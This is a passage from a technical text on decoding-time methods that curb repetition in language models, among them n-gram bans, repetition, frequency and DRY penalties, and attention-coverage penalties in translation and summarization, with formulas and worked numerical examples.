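A ban stops a verbatim loop early. The model can write the span once and then at most $n-1$ tokens of the second copy, so under a trigram ban a loop over a 20-token sentence can run for 22 tokens before the wording has to change. But the model can still repeat the content if it changes at least one word in every three.

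The ban can also damage names. Suppose a summary mentions Maria Okonkwo, and the model's vocabulary splits her name into "Maria", "Ok", "onk" and "wo". At the second mention, the model writes "Maria" and "Ok", but the ban then blocks "onk" because it would complete an earlier trigram. If the next most probable piece is "afor", the summary now mentions a Maria Okafor, who does not exist. Using the surname alone does not help, since "Ok", "onk" and "wo" also form a trigram. Beam search may avoid the error if another partial summary has used "she" at that point, but greedy decoding keeps only one partial summary. Fan, Ma and Li (2026) note in *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* that n-gram bans and penalties on single tokens can both suppress legitimate repeats like these.

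### Choosing n and the text to check

A ban with n = 1 would allow each token only once, including articles and full stops. With n = 2, phrases such as "of the" and "New York" could each occur only once. Larger values interfere less with ordinary language but allow more repetition. For example, a ban on repeated four-token runs would miss the Gemma model's numbered list of 41 "Volans" entries for the same reason that rep-4 does, while a trigram ban would act on the second entry.

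The right value also depends on length. The summaries in one of Paulus and colleagues' datasets averaged 53 tokens. A summary of that length has 51 trigrams, and so 1,275 pairs of trigrams that could match by coincidence. An answer of 3,000 tokens has about 4.5 million such pairs, roughly 3,500 times as many. So even if human summaries almost never break a rule, a long report or a computer program will break the same rule many times.

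Developers also have to decide which text to check. Paulus and colleagues checked only the words already written in the current summary, so their model could copy any phrase from the article once. If the check had included the article, the model could not have copied a phrase such as "European Central Bank" from it even once. In a chatbot, the prompt and the answer form a single sequence of tokens, so a rule that checks the whole sequence also bans phrases from the user's question. Weidmann and colleagues consider hard bans unusable in systems that must quote their evidence word for word. Reasoning models have a similar problem even when the check covers only the output. If the model's working contains "x = 12", a trigram ban could prevent the final answer from repeating it.

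#### Vocabularies of single bytes

Bans on short n-grams work especially badly for models that read and write single bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a common Chinese character takes three. A trigram ban would let such a model write the letters "the" only once, even inside words like "other" and "then", and each common Chinese character only once.

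Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted the open model Qwen3.8-27B to a vocabulary of 384 entries, made up of the 256 possible bytes and special symbols. In earlier pilot models, they tried a rule that forbade repetition at the byte level. It intervened in 41% of decoding steps because English, mathematical notation and code all often reuse short strings of bytes.

A longer n-gram would help, but it isn't an exact substitute for a ban on token trigrams. The original model's tokens average 4.35 bytes of English, so three tokens cover about 13 bytes. A ban on 13-byte runs can take effect in the middle of a word, while a ban on token trigrams can act only between tokens. Zhang and colleagues instead left the probabilities unchanged until a repetition had continued for 1,024 steps, then forced the model to end its reasoning or its answer.

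### Penalties on single tokens

Graded penalties were originally meant to make near-greedy decoding usable. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, pointed out that a good model asked for the capital of Australia gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Sydney and Melbourne. Sampling will sometimes choose a wrong city, while greedy decoding gives the right one but tends to loop in longer text. They therefore proposed decoding greedily, or almost greedily, while dividing the logit of every token already generated by a constant $\theta$:

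$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/(T I_i)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/(T I_j)}}, \qquad I_i = \begin{cases}\theta & \text{if token } i \text{ has already been generated}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. A $\theta$ of 1 changes nothing, and Keskar and colleagues found that about 1.2 gave a good balance with greedy decoding. At that setting, a used token's logit of 12 drops to 10, so an unused token with a logit of 11 overtakes it. They added that the method works only if the model's probabilities are reliable.

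The formula goes wrong when a logit is negative. Dividing −6 by 1.2 gives −5, which makes the repeated token more probable. A user reported this to Hugging Face, which maintains the Transformers library, in December 2019. The accepted fix, now usually called the repetition penalty, multiplies negative logits instead:

$$z'_i = \begin{cases} z_i/\theta & \text{if } z_i \ge 0\\ z_i\,\theta & \text{if } z_i < 0\end{cases}$$

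#### The arbitrary zero

The fixed version always lowers the token's probability, but by an amount that depends on how far the logit is from zero. That distance is arbitrary, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and training never determines where the logits sit relative to zero.

Suppose a model gives three tokens logits of 2, 1 and 0, and has already used the first. Before any penalty, that token's probability is 0.67. The table shows the effect of a penalty of 1.3 on four equivalent versions of the model, each made by adding a different constant to all three logits.

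| Constant added | Logit of the repeated token | Logit after the penalty | Amount removed | Probability after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −3 | −3.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 7 | 5.38 | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 22 | 16.92 | 5.08 | 0.01 |

In the first two versions, the repeated token is still the most probable one, so greedy decoding would repeat it. In the other two, the second token is more probable.

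Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, measured the effect in real models. The share of already-used tokens with positive logits ranged from 17% in GPT-2 to 95% in a Qwen coding model, so the same setting multiplies most of these logits in one model and divides most of them in the other. Hollows then ran each of five models twice with greedy decoding, adding 5 to every logit in one run and subtracting 5 in the other. Without a penalty, the two runs matched at all 40,000 positions. With a penalty of 1.3, they differed at 58% to 96% of positions across the models.

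Those percentages overstate how often the penalty changes an individual choice, because once two texts diverge, they stay different. In four of the five models, the typical pair of texts diverged within the first ten tokens. The shift also changed the strength of the penalty. In GPT-2 Large, the penalty lowered the log probability of 200 tokens of text by 235 units with the model's original logits, and by 57 after Hollows had shifted them so that their median was zero.

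If the top token has already appeared and has a positive logit $z$, the penalty makes greedy decoding choose an unused runner-up whenever the gap between their logits is smaller than $z(1 - 1/\theta)$. For a logit of 20 and a penalty of 1.3, this threshold is 4.6, so the runner-up can win even when the top token is up to 100 times as probable. For a logit of 5, the runner-up wins only if the top token is less than about 3 times as probable. This rule predicted the changes in a code-writing model almost perfectly at nearly 49,000 positions. Many of the affected tokens in code are closing brackets and commas, which the language requires.

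Hollows found the same formula in 15 inference programs, which run trained models. One of them, Ollama, applies a penalty of 1.1 by default. A simple fix is to apply the penalty to log probabilities, which do not change when a constant is added to every logit. Log probabilities are never positive, so the rule always multiplies them by $\theta$, which is the same as raising the token's probability to the power $\theta$ and then rescaling. The Transformers library already does this in beam search but not in greedy decoding or sampling, so the same penalty setting has different effects depending on the decoding method.

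The repaired penalty is weak against the strongest loops. To make the second most likely token overtake the top one, $\theta$ must exceed the second token's log probability divided by the top token's. If the top token has a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.3, a $\theta$ of 2.4 is enough. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.005, $\theta$ has to be above 500. In four of seven models, no $\theta$ up to 10 reduced repetition as much as an ordinary penalty of 1.15.

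#### Presence and frequency penalties

Two other common penalties subtract from the logit, so the position of zero doesn't matter. The presence penalty $\alpha_p$ subtracts a fixed amount from every token that has already appeared, and the frequency penalty $\alpha_f$ subtracts an amount for each appearance. If token $i$ has appeared $c_i$ times, then

$$z'_i = z_i - \alpha_p\,[c_i > 0] - \alpha_f\,c_i$$

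where the bracket equals 1 if the token has appeared and 0 if not. Subtracting $d$ from a logit divides the token's odds by $e^d$. A presence penalty of 1 therefore divides the odds by 2.7, whether the token has appeared once or a hundred times. A frequency penalty of 0.5 divides them by 1.6 after one appearance and by about 148 after ten.

The frequency penalty grows each time a token is used, so it suppresses common words as well as loops. If "the" makes up 6% of a text, it has appeared 60 times after 1,000 words. A frequency penalty of 0.1 then subtracts 6 from its logit, which divides its odds by about 400. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, found that the reasoning model QwQ-32B broke down in this way on a competition mathematics problem with greedy decoding and a frequency penalty of 0.3. It repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then switched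 to another and repeated that. They argue that the repetition penalty has the opposite weakness because it ignores how often a token has appeared, and that raising it enough to stop loops prevents the model from using spaces and full stops normally.

One remedy, from Fan and colleagues, is to penalize a token only if it appears more often than its frequency in a reference collection predicts. Their formula multiplies a word's probability by 0.23 if the word normally makes up 1% of text but has filled 10 of the last 100 positions, and by 0.98 if it normally makes up half of text and has filled 51 of the last 100.

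Single-token penalties do not work on a vocabulary of bytes. Every common byte appears within a few steps, so a presence penalty subtracts the same amount from almost all the useful tokens and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. A frequency penalty lowers common letters more than rare ones, whether or not a phrase is repeating. Zhang and colleagues tried both penalties on repetitive output from their byte-level model and saw no effect.

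### Penalties on repeated phrases

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes a token only if it would continue a phrase that has already occurred. Weidmann published it in 2024, and several popular programs for running models locally now include it, among them llama.cpp. For each candidate token $v$, it finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the text that also occurred earlier with $v$ as the next token. If that run has $m(v)$ tokens, the penalty is

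$$d(v) = \begin{cases}\lambda\, b^{\,m(v) - a} & \text{if } m(v) \ge a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the default settings in llama.cpp ($\lambda = 0.8$, $b = 1.75$ and $a = 2$), the penalty grows quickly with the length of the match.

| Matching tokens | Amount subtracted | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 2.45 | 12 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 73 |
| 6 | 7.50 | 1,800 |
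| 7 | 13.1 | 500,000 |

In the earlier example, the first summary ends in "the mayor", which matches the two tokens before "opened" in the old sentence. DRY reduces the lead of "opened" over "said" from 2.4 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1, so greedy decoding would still choose "opened". But each further word copied from the old sentence makes the match longer. Once the text repeats "the mayor opened the bridge", greedy decoding would continue with "on" only if the model assigned it more than 73 times the probability of the best alternative.

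The model can usually still repeat Maria Okonkwo's name correctly under this penalty. At the second mention, the penalty subtracts 0.8 from the score of "onk" and 1.4 from the score of "wo", but a model that strongly favors those tokens can easily still generate them. The penalty is larger if the words before the name also match, and it can still cause errors in long names or titles.

DRY stops matching at tokens called sequence breakers, which by default are those containing a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. It never penalizes the breakers themselves. They protect text that has to repeat, such as the speaker's name at the start of every line of a dialogue. Weidmann and colleagues found that DRY wrongly penalized formatting tokens more than 23 times as often without the breakers.

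The Lempel–Ziv (LZ) penalty that Ginart and colleagues proposed uses data compression to decide what counts as repetition. Compression programs of the Lempel–Ziv family, on which formats such as gzip rely, store a repeated passage as a pointer to its earlier copy. A pointer to a match of $L$ tokens that occurred $D$ tokens ago takes $\log_2 L + \log_2 D + 1$ bits, while a token with no match takes $\log_2 |A| + 1$ bits, where $|A|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The penalty calculates how many bits each candidate token would add to the compressed text, $\Delta|C|$, and raises its logit in proportion:

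$$z'_v = z_v + \alpha\,\Delta|C|(v)$$

For a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, a token with no match adds 18 bits, while a token that extends a match from seven tokens to eight adds only $\log_2 8 - \log_2 7$, or about 0.2 bits. Raising the new token's score by $18\alpha$ and the repeated one's by $0.2\alpha$ has the same effect as subtracting $17.8\alpha$ from the repeated one's. Unlike DRY's penalty, this penalty hardly grows with the length of the match, because even extending a match from one token to two adds only 1 bit.

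Ginart and colleagues search for matches in a long window of fixed size, so a passage stops counting as a match once it falls outside the window. They expect their method to do worse when a user wants repetition, such as the letter "a" written 100 times.

### Bounded and growing penalties

Chen and Wang used the log-odds of the loop token to work out how large a penalty applied before truncation must be to unlock a position in a loop. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, odds of 9 lock a position, so a penalty that subtracts $d$ from the log-odds leaves the position locked whenever the original odds were at least $9e^d$.

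| Largest possible penalty | Loop token's probability at which a lock is certain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.9945 |

A bounded penalty, one with a fixed maximum, therefore only raises the threshold, and self-reinforcement can push a loop token past the new one too. In the eleven models that Chen and Wang tested, the median log-odds of a loop token after 200 copies ranged from about 6 to 18. Undoing a log-odds of 6 takes a penalty of at least 3.8, and undoing 18 takes at least 15.8.

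These minimum figures assume that the penalty does not affect the alternatives. But presence and frequency penalties also lower any alternative that has already appeared, so only tokens new to the text are sure to escape them. Suppose the loop token has a probability of 0.99, other words already in the text share 0.009 and new words share 0.001. If the penalty lowers only the loop token, the position unlocks once the penalty passes 2.4. If it also lowers the other words already in the text, unlocking may take a penalty of up to 4.7.

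A growing penalty increases without limit as the loop continues. Chen and Wang proved that such a penalty is certain to end the loop under top-p sampling, as long as the probability of new words doesn't shrink towards zero. The penalty unlocks the position and also drives the chance of completing another copy towards zero.

A frequency penalty that counts the whole text grows with every copy of a loop, but one that counts only recent tokens has a maximum. By default, llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens. In a 10-token loop, a token that occurs once per copy appears at most seven times in that window, so a frequency penalty of 0.5 per occurrence can subtract at most 3.5 from the token's logit. In a 32-token loop, it can subtract at most 1.

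Chen and Wang applied these penalties to the same 150 spans per model they had used to test truncation. The table shows the share of spans that stayed locked under top-p sampling at 0.9, as a range across the eleven models.

| Penalty | Amount subtracted from a loop token | Spans still locked |
|---|---|---|
| Presence, 1.0 | Always 1 | 19–100% |
| Frequency 0.5, last 64 tokens | At most 0.5 for each appearance in the window | 15–99% |
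| Repetition penalty, mild, last 64 tokens | Fixed share of the logit | 7–99% |
| Repetition penalty, strong, last 64 tokens | Larger fixed share of the logit | 0–35% |
| Frequency, whole text | Grows by a fixed amount per copy | 0% |
| DRY | Grows exponentially with the length of the match, up to a breaker | 0–2% |

The lowest figures for the first three penalties all come from Gemma-2-2B, whose loops were easier to break. In the other ten models, the presence penalty left at least 77% of the spans locked.

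A penalty that grows steadily can take many repetitions to break a loop. The largest margin that Chen and Wang measured, in Qwen3-8B, would take a penalty of 37.6 to overcome. A frequency penalty of 0.5 needs 76 copies to reach that amount if the token occurs once per copy. In one of their tests with a whole-text frequency penalty, Qwen3-8B still had a locked span at the 86th repetition. Meanwhile, the penalty also builds up on every ordinary word in the text, as it did in QwQ-32B. Penalties on phrases can grow much faster because they leave most ordinary words alone.

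### Where sequence breakers stop DRY from growing

Without breakers, DRY's match grows by the length of the repeated span with every copy, and the penalty soon becomes very large. A breaker inside the span resets the match in every copy. If the longest stretch of the loop without a breaker has $g$ tokens, the match before any token in it can have at most $g - 1$ tokens, however often the loop repeats, so the penalty never exceeds $\lambda b^{\,g-1-a}$, or zero if $g$ is 2 or less.

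JSON, a common data format, has breakers almost everywhere. Suppose a model keeps repeating the line `"city": "Paris",` and each word or punctuation mark is one token. The quotation marks, colon and newline are all breakers, so no stretch between them is longer than one token, and DRY subtracts nothing even after a thousand copies. A line of dialogue such as "Anna: I really do not know." has six tokens between the colon and the newline, if the full stop counts as one. The largest penalty in that line is 4.29, so the line stays locked if every token in it has a probability above about 0.9985.

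Chen and Wang tested this by taking the first 24 tokens of 40 sentences for each model and inserting a colon at regular intervals. The table shows the results for the spans that top-p sampling alone had locked.

| Tokens between colons | Largest DRY penalty | Lock certain above this probability | Spans still locked with DRY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.900 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.952 | 98% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.973 | 94% |
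| 6 | 4.29 | 0.9985 | 61% |
| 8 | 13.1 | 0.9999998 | 0.2% |

DRY unlocked all 2,843 spans when the inserted marks were semicolons, which are not breakers. Both sets of texts were equally choppy, so the colons themselves must cause the failure.

The same limit appeared when models wrote freely. Across six models, 199 loops occurred with DRY on, and none had more than seven tokens between breakers. DRY removed the loops with longer stretches, but in four of the test runs, loops with stretches of five tokens or fewer rose from 70 to 83. Chen and Wang suggest that a model steered out of one loop can fall into another that DRY cannot reach. Removing the breakers would let DRY reach these loops, but it would also penalize the punctuation that JSON requires.

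#### Counting copies instead of measuring length

Chen and Wang proposed a count term that keeps growing whether or not the loop contains breakers. It takes the last 24 tokens and counts the earlier places where the same 24 tokens occurred with $v$ as the next token. If there are $c(v)$ such places, the penalty with their settings is

$$d_{\text{count}}(v) = \begin{cases} 0.8 \times 3^{\,c(v)-2} & \text{if } c(v) \ge 2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

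The penalty is 0.8 after two earlier occurrences, 2.4 after three, 7.2 after four, 21.6 after five and 64.8 after six. The last is enough to end even the strongest loop measured. The penalty ignores breakers when comparing the 24 tokens, but it can still apply to them.

The Paris line has nine tokens, so the first 24-token matches appear after about three copies. Every token in the line has a penalty of at least 0.8 from five copies on, at least 7.2 after seven, and at least 64.8 after nine, while DRY's penalty is still zero. The program looks back over only 4,096 tokens, which limits the count, but the count can still get high enough to break the strongest measured loop for any span of up to 678 tokens.

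A program can use the count term alone or combine it with DRY by applying whichever penalty is larger, a method Chen and Wang call DRY-C. In their tests on repeated spans, no spans remained locked at the end with either version.

They also tried turning the count term into a hard ban on any token with a count of two or more. This allows each 25-token run to appear at most twice, and it left no detectable loops in the two models they tested. A ban on such long runs would not block Maria Okonkwo's name unless the words around it also repeated.

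DRY penalizes requested repetition earlier than the count term does. If a user asks for a 40-token sentence five times and the sentence contains no breakers, DRY subtracts 13.1 at the eighth token of the second copy. If the count term is used alone and counts only the answer, it doesn't penalize the second copy. Its penalty reaches 0.8 late in the third copy, 2.4 late in the fourth and 7.2 late in the fifth.

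## Coverage penalties on repeated attention to the source

Translation and summarization models work from a source text, so coverage methods can detect repetition by adding up the attention a model has paid to each source token. Bans and graded penalties compare new words with words already written. A model that keeps attending to the same source words will probably say the same thing again, so coverage methods discourage it from returning to them.

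### Keeping track of translated words

Statistical translation systems that predate neural ones already tracked which source words they had translated. They kept a list with a 0 or 1 for every source word, as Tu, Lu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation*. For a four-word sentence, the list began as 0, 0, 0, 0. After the system translated the second and third words, the list became 0, 1, 1, 0, and the system could not translate those two again. It finished when every entry was 1, so it could not translate a source word twice or skip one.

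Neural systems had no such list, and they made both mistakes. In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, a model translated the Chinese word for "close" twice and left out the word for "were forced to". *Temporal Attention Model for Neural Machine Translation* (Sankaran, Mi and colleagues, 2016) includes a German sentence about a fast-food protest whose English translation contained "at McDonald 's at McDonald 's". The paper also reports that some fragments were repeated up to eight times.

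The neural counterpart of the list is a running total of the attention each source word has received. The model distributes one unit of attention over the source for each output word, so a source word's total is a rough estimate of how much of it has been translated. The total for a fully translated word should not always be 1, because the Chinese word for "were forced to" needs three English words, while the word for "airports" needs one. Tu and colleagues therefore had the network estimate how many words each source word should produce, and divided the running total by that number. They used the result as an extra input when calculating the next attention weights.

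They also tried adding a training loss for any gap between a source word's total attention and its expected number of output words, but translation quality got worse every time. They pointed out that the network's representation of a source word also describes the words around it, so attending to a position is not the same as translating the word there. The same objection applies to every method below.

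### Scoring translations for neglected words

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), by Wu, Schuster and colleagues, uses the totals only to rank translations during beam search. If $a_i^t$ is the attention that output token $t$ pays to source token $i$, the score of a translation $y$ of a source $x$ is

$$s(y,x) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{lp(y)} + \beta \sum_i \log\Big(\min\Big(\sum_t a_i^t,\; 1\Big)\Big), \qquad lp(y) = \left(\frac{5+|y|}{6}\right)^{\alpha}$$

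The divisor $lp(y)$ stops beam search from favouring short translations, whose log probabilities are closer to zero. Suppose a source has four tokens, and after three output tokens their attention totals are 1.6, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\beta = 0.2$, the setting Wu and colleagues chose, the last three tokens lower the score by 0.02, 0.24 and 0.32. The first does not lower it, because the formula caps each total at 1.

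This term therefore penalizes omission and discourages repetition only indirectly, since attention that goes to one word twice isn't available for the others. On English–French translation, setting both the length and coverage parameters to 0.2 raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4, but the length adjustment alone could raise it to 31.2. Both adjustments helped less after Wu and colleagues trained the model further with reinforcement learning aimed at translation quality. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) reports no gain from a coverage penalty once the length penalty was large enough. Much of the coverage penalty's benefit in translation may come from avoiding outputs that stop too early.

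The formula would be a poor fit for summaries, which must omit most of the source. A 56-token summary of a 400-token article has 56 units of attention to distribute, or 0.14 per source token. Even if it spread them evenly, the penalty would be 157 at $\beta = 0.2$, and it would be larger for a summary that concentrated on the important sentences.

### A training loss for returning to the same words

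See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, adapted coverage to news summaries by penalizing only the attention that overlaps with earlier attention. Their network could either generate a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the article, using its attention weights as the copying probabilities. They defined a coverage vector $c^t$, the sum of all attention before step $t$, and a coverage loss:

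$$c^t = \sum_{t'=0}^{t-1} a^{t'}, \qquad \text{covloss}_t = \sum_i \min(a_i^t,\; c_i^t)$$

Suppose the source has three tokens and the first output token has attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which become the coverage vector. If the next token has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is the overlap with the coverage vector, 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. If attention instead moves to the third source token, with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the loss is only 0.3. The loss at each step cannot exceed 1, and a source word that the summary ignores adds nothing to the loss.

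The coverage vector also enters the attention calculation, so the network has a record of where it has attended. See and colleagues first trained the network without coverage, then added the vector and the loss, with a weight of 1, for 3,000 more updates. This stage took about 1% of the total training time and lowered the average coverage loss from about 0.5 to 0.2. Afterwards, the network's summaries contained about as many duplicate n-grams as human-written ones.

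One of their example articles reports a tennis match between Andy Murray and Dominic Thiem. Without coverage, both sentences of the network's summary said that the 21-year-old Austrian had given Murray a scare. With coverage, the summary gave the result and the score once, then mentioned Murray's next opponent and an earlier defeat for Thiem.

See and colleagues found that the coverage vector did not noticeably reduce repetition without the coverage loss. Tu and colleagues had improved translation with the vector alone, perhaps because a human translation usually deals with every source word, so knowing which words are finished helps to predict the next one. A human summary skips most of the article, which makes the same record less informative. Training with coverage from the start hurt overall performance, and doubling the weight of the loss reduced overlap in attention but made the network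 worse at predicting the human summaries.

### Informing attention or overriding it

Temporal attention, which Sankaran and colleagues developed for translation, changes the attention weights directly. Attention begins with a positive raw weight $u_i^t$ for each source token, which the network normally divides by the sum over all source tokens. Temporal attention first divides each raw weight by the total of that token's earlier raw weights:

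$$b_i^t = \frac{u_i^t}{\sum_{k<t} u_i^k}, \qquad a_i^t = \frac{b_i^t}{\sum_j b_j^t}$$

Suppose the raw weights of three source tokens are 7, 2 and 1 at the first step, and 6, 3 and 1 at the second. Ordinary attention at the second step would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing each second-step weight by its first-step weight instead gives 0.86, 1.5 and 1, which become attention weights of about 0.26, 0.45 and 0.30. Attention to the first token drops by more than half, as intended. But the third token's share triples, although its raw weight was low both times. The method can't distinguish a word that the model hasn't used yet from one that it should ignore.

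See and colleagues tried temporal attention on summaries and found it too destructive. They suggested that it is better to give the attention mechanism information about its past choices than to override them. Their evidence was their own failed attempt and a comparison in which coverage raised ROUGE by more than temporal attention had in another team's model. That evidence is suggestive at best, since the two models differed in other ways. In Sankaran and colleagues' translation experiments, temporal attention did better than a method that supplied coverage as an input. Supplying coverage was not enough for See and colleagues either, because their network made no use of the coverage vector until the loss rewarded it for spreading its attention.

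### A penalty applied only during decoding

Gehrmann, Deng and Rush (2018), in *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization*, left the trained network alone and changed the beam-search score. Their penalty for a source of $n$ tokens is

$$cp(x;y) = \beta\Big(-n + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\Big(1,\; \sum_t a_i^t\Big)\Big)$$

A source token with a total of 1 or less contributes exactly 1 to the sum, which the $-n$ cancels, so only attention above 1 costs anything. In the four-token example, the maxima are 1.6, 1, 1 and 1, so the excess is 4.6 − 4 = 0.6. With their $\beta$ of 10, the penalty is 6. The two decoding-time formulas charge for opposite errors:

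| Total attention on the source token | Lowers the score in Wu and colleagues' formula ($\beta = 0.2$) by | Lowers the score in Gehrmann and colleagues' formula ($\beta = 10$) by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0 |

Gehrmann and colleagues print the term as added to the score, as in the Google formula. But Google's term is never positive, while this one is never negative, so adding it would reward repeated attention. For the term to work as the penalty they describe, the decoder has to subtract it:

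$$s(x,y) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{lp(y)} - cp(x;y)$$

A penalty of 6 is very large here. The length adjustment is the same as Google's, with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 1.4. At $\alpha = 1$, a 55-token summary has its log probability divided by 10, so a penalty of 6 cancels a lead of 60 in log probability. This is close to a ban, if beam search has kept a less repetitive summary to switch to.

The penalty affects only the comparison between different partial summaries. It cannot help choose between two next words for the same partial summary, because the network computes its attention before it picks the word, so every candidate word has the same attention totals and the same penalty. Greedy decoding keeps one partial text, so it would write the same words with or without the penalty. The penalty also has no effect when sampling a single text, which is how chatbots normally write.

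Gehrmann and colleagues' penalty matched the ROUGE scores of the full coverage mechanism without any new parameters or extra training. So, at least by that measure, an intervention after training can work as well as one built into training. Unlike temporal attention, the penalty left the attention weights unchanged and affected only how the candidate summaries were ranked.

### What coverage and n-gram bans each miss

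A coverage penalty can catch a fact repeated in new words. For example, a summary might say "the mayor opened the bridge on Monday" and then "the bridge was opened by the mayor". The sentences have no trigram in common, so a trigram ban allows both. But if the article mentions the opening only once, the model probably attends to the same few words while writing each sentence, and the total attention on each of those words rises well above 1.

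A coverage penalty can miss repetition when the source repeats itself. One of Gehrmann and colleagues' test articles, about Angela Merkel's Easter holiday, contains the phrase "her husband, chemistry professor joachim sauer" twice. A model could copy the first occurrence and later the second, with total attention of about 1 on each source token. The coverage penalty would be zero, while a trigram ban would stop the second copy after two tokens. News articles often restate their main facts, so there are many opportunities for this kind of repetition.

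Coverage can also penalize legitimate reuse. Suppose an article names Maria Okonkwo once and a summary has to name her in two sentences. If the model copies "Ok", "onk" and "wo" from the same place both times, each piece has a total of 2, and Gehrmann and colleagues' penalty is 30. The penalty would probably be smaller in practice, because articles tend to mention an important person several times, and See and colleagues observed that their network often spread its attention over several occurrences of a word while copying it. Unlike a trigram ban, the penalty can't turn Okonkwo into Okafor, because it is the same for every possible next piece. It can only raise the rank of another partial summary, such as one that uses "she".

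### More copying from the source

Coverage makes summaries more extractive, meaning they take more of their wording from the source. In *Point-less*, Boutkan, Rau and colleagues (2019) trained See and colleagues' type of network with and without coverage and counted the n-grams in its summaries that did not occur in the source article.

| Summaries | New runs of four tokens | New sentences |
|---|---|---|
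| Without coverage | 16.25% | 82.50% |
| With coverage | 12.80% | 79.52% |
| Written by people | 81.94% | 98.97% |

In a version of the network with four attention heads, coverage also reduced the share of repeated trigrams from 0.19 to 0.06, but the summaries became less original.

Copying a passage in order is the easiest way to avoid a coverage loss. If attention moves along a sentence one word at a time, each source token receives about one unit and the overlap stays near zero. A model that paraphrases tends to attend to the same source words more than once. In See and colleagues' example, a model can produce "beat" by attending to "victorious" and "win" in the article. If the summary later mentions the victory again, attending to either word adds to the loss. This explanation fits Boutkan and colleagues' numbers, but they did not test it.

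Some of the lost originality does not matter, because new n-grams can be mistakes. See and colleagues noted that their network without copying produced more new n-grams partly by making up facts. Coverage is also responsible for only a small part of the copying. Their final model copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for human summaries, but even in summaries from the network without coverage, more than four fifths of the four-token runs came from the article.

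Boutkan and colleagues then tried to reduce copying by penalizing it during training. The stricter of their two losses, which mainly discouraged copying common words, roughly doubled the share of new four-token sequences to 25.50% in the single-headed network with coverage. But repetition increased. In the four-headed version, the share of repeated trigrams rose from 0.06 to 0.13 with coverage, and from 0.19 to 0.27 without it. Networks of this type thus had trouble avoiding copying and repetition at the same time.

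### Decoder-only models

All these methods need a usable attention map, with one set of weights over the source for each output token. The networks that See and colleagues trained had such a map because a single attention mechanism connected the encoder, which reads the source, to the decoder, which writes the output. The networks also used these weights to copy words from the source, so the weights directly affected which words appeared.

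Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have many attention heads in many layers, so a coverage penalty has no obvious single set of attention weights to use. Gehrmann and colleagues chose one head of their Transformer at random and trained the model to use its weights for copying. A model without such training has no head with that role. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026), a study of how well software tests cover the requirements in a prompt, warns that individual attention scores are hard to interpret reliably because there are so many heads and layers.

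Decoder-only models, the design behind almost all chatbots, add a further complication because they process the source and their own output as one sequence. Their attention weights at each step therefore cover the instructions, the source and the text they have just written. To get one attention map from such a model, *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), a study of how models describe objects in images, averages the heads in each layer, sets attention to the first token to zero because that token receives a disproportionate share, rescales the remaining weights and averages the layers.

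The threshold of 1 then loses its meaning. If only 20% of the attention at each step goes to the source, a source word that receives all of that share twice has a total of 0.4, so Gehrmann and colleagues' penalty would be zero. Rescaling the source weights to sum to 1 would fix this, but it would also give full weight to steps where the model may hardly use the source, such as writing "of" or closing a bracket.

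Even if attention accurately tracked which parts of the source a model had used, changing it might not give enough control over the output. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment that increased four language models' attention to function words, such as "the" and "of", by 16% to 24%. Three of the models did not show the improvements that researchers had expected from the models' average attention patterns. The models were small and the experiment did not test repetition, but the result is a reason not to assume that changing average attention will change the output as expected.

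Coverage penalties are also hard to implement because fast inference software doesn't normally return attention weights. For *History-Aware Cross-Attention Reinforcement*, Kiruluta, Lemos and Burity (2025) had to modify the internals of one such program, vLLM, to copy the weights out during generation, because the ordinary method of extracting them made generation three to five times slower.

#### Attempts from 2025 and 2026

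Few attempts to apply coverage to decoder-only models seem to have appeared in these two years, and the closest ones change the method considerably. Kiruluta and colleagues use attention as a reward for reinforcement learning, in a method originally designed for encoder-decoder models. Their coverage term is the average attention to important words in the prompt and the earlier conversation, so it rises even if attention goes to the same important word every time. It therefore encourages attention instead of penalizing repeated attention, though a separate term penalizes n-grams that the response shares with the conversation so far.

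The closest relative is in Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *The Laws of Context Allocation*, which concerns systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Their system writes several answers in a row, and the aim is for each to use evidence that the earlier ones missed. Instead of reading attention weights, they remove one document at a time and measure how much less probable the existing answer becomes. A document that causes a large drop must have contributed to the answer. For the next answer, they adjust the logits $\ell$:

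$$\ell' = \ell(\text{all}) + \alpha\,\big[\ell(\text{all except overused}) - \ell(\text{overused only})\big]$$

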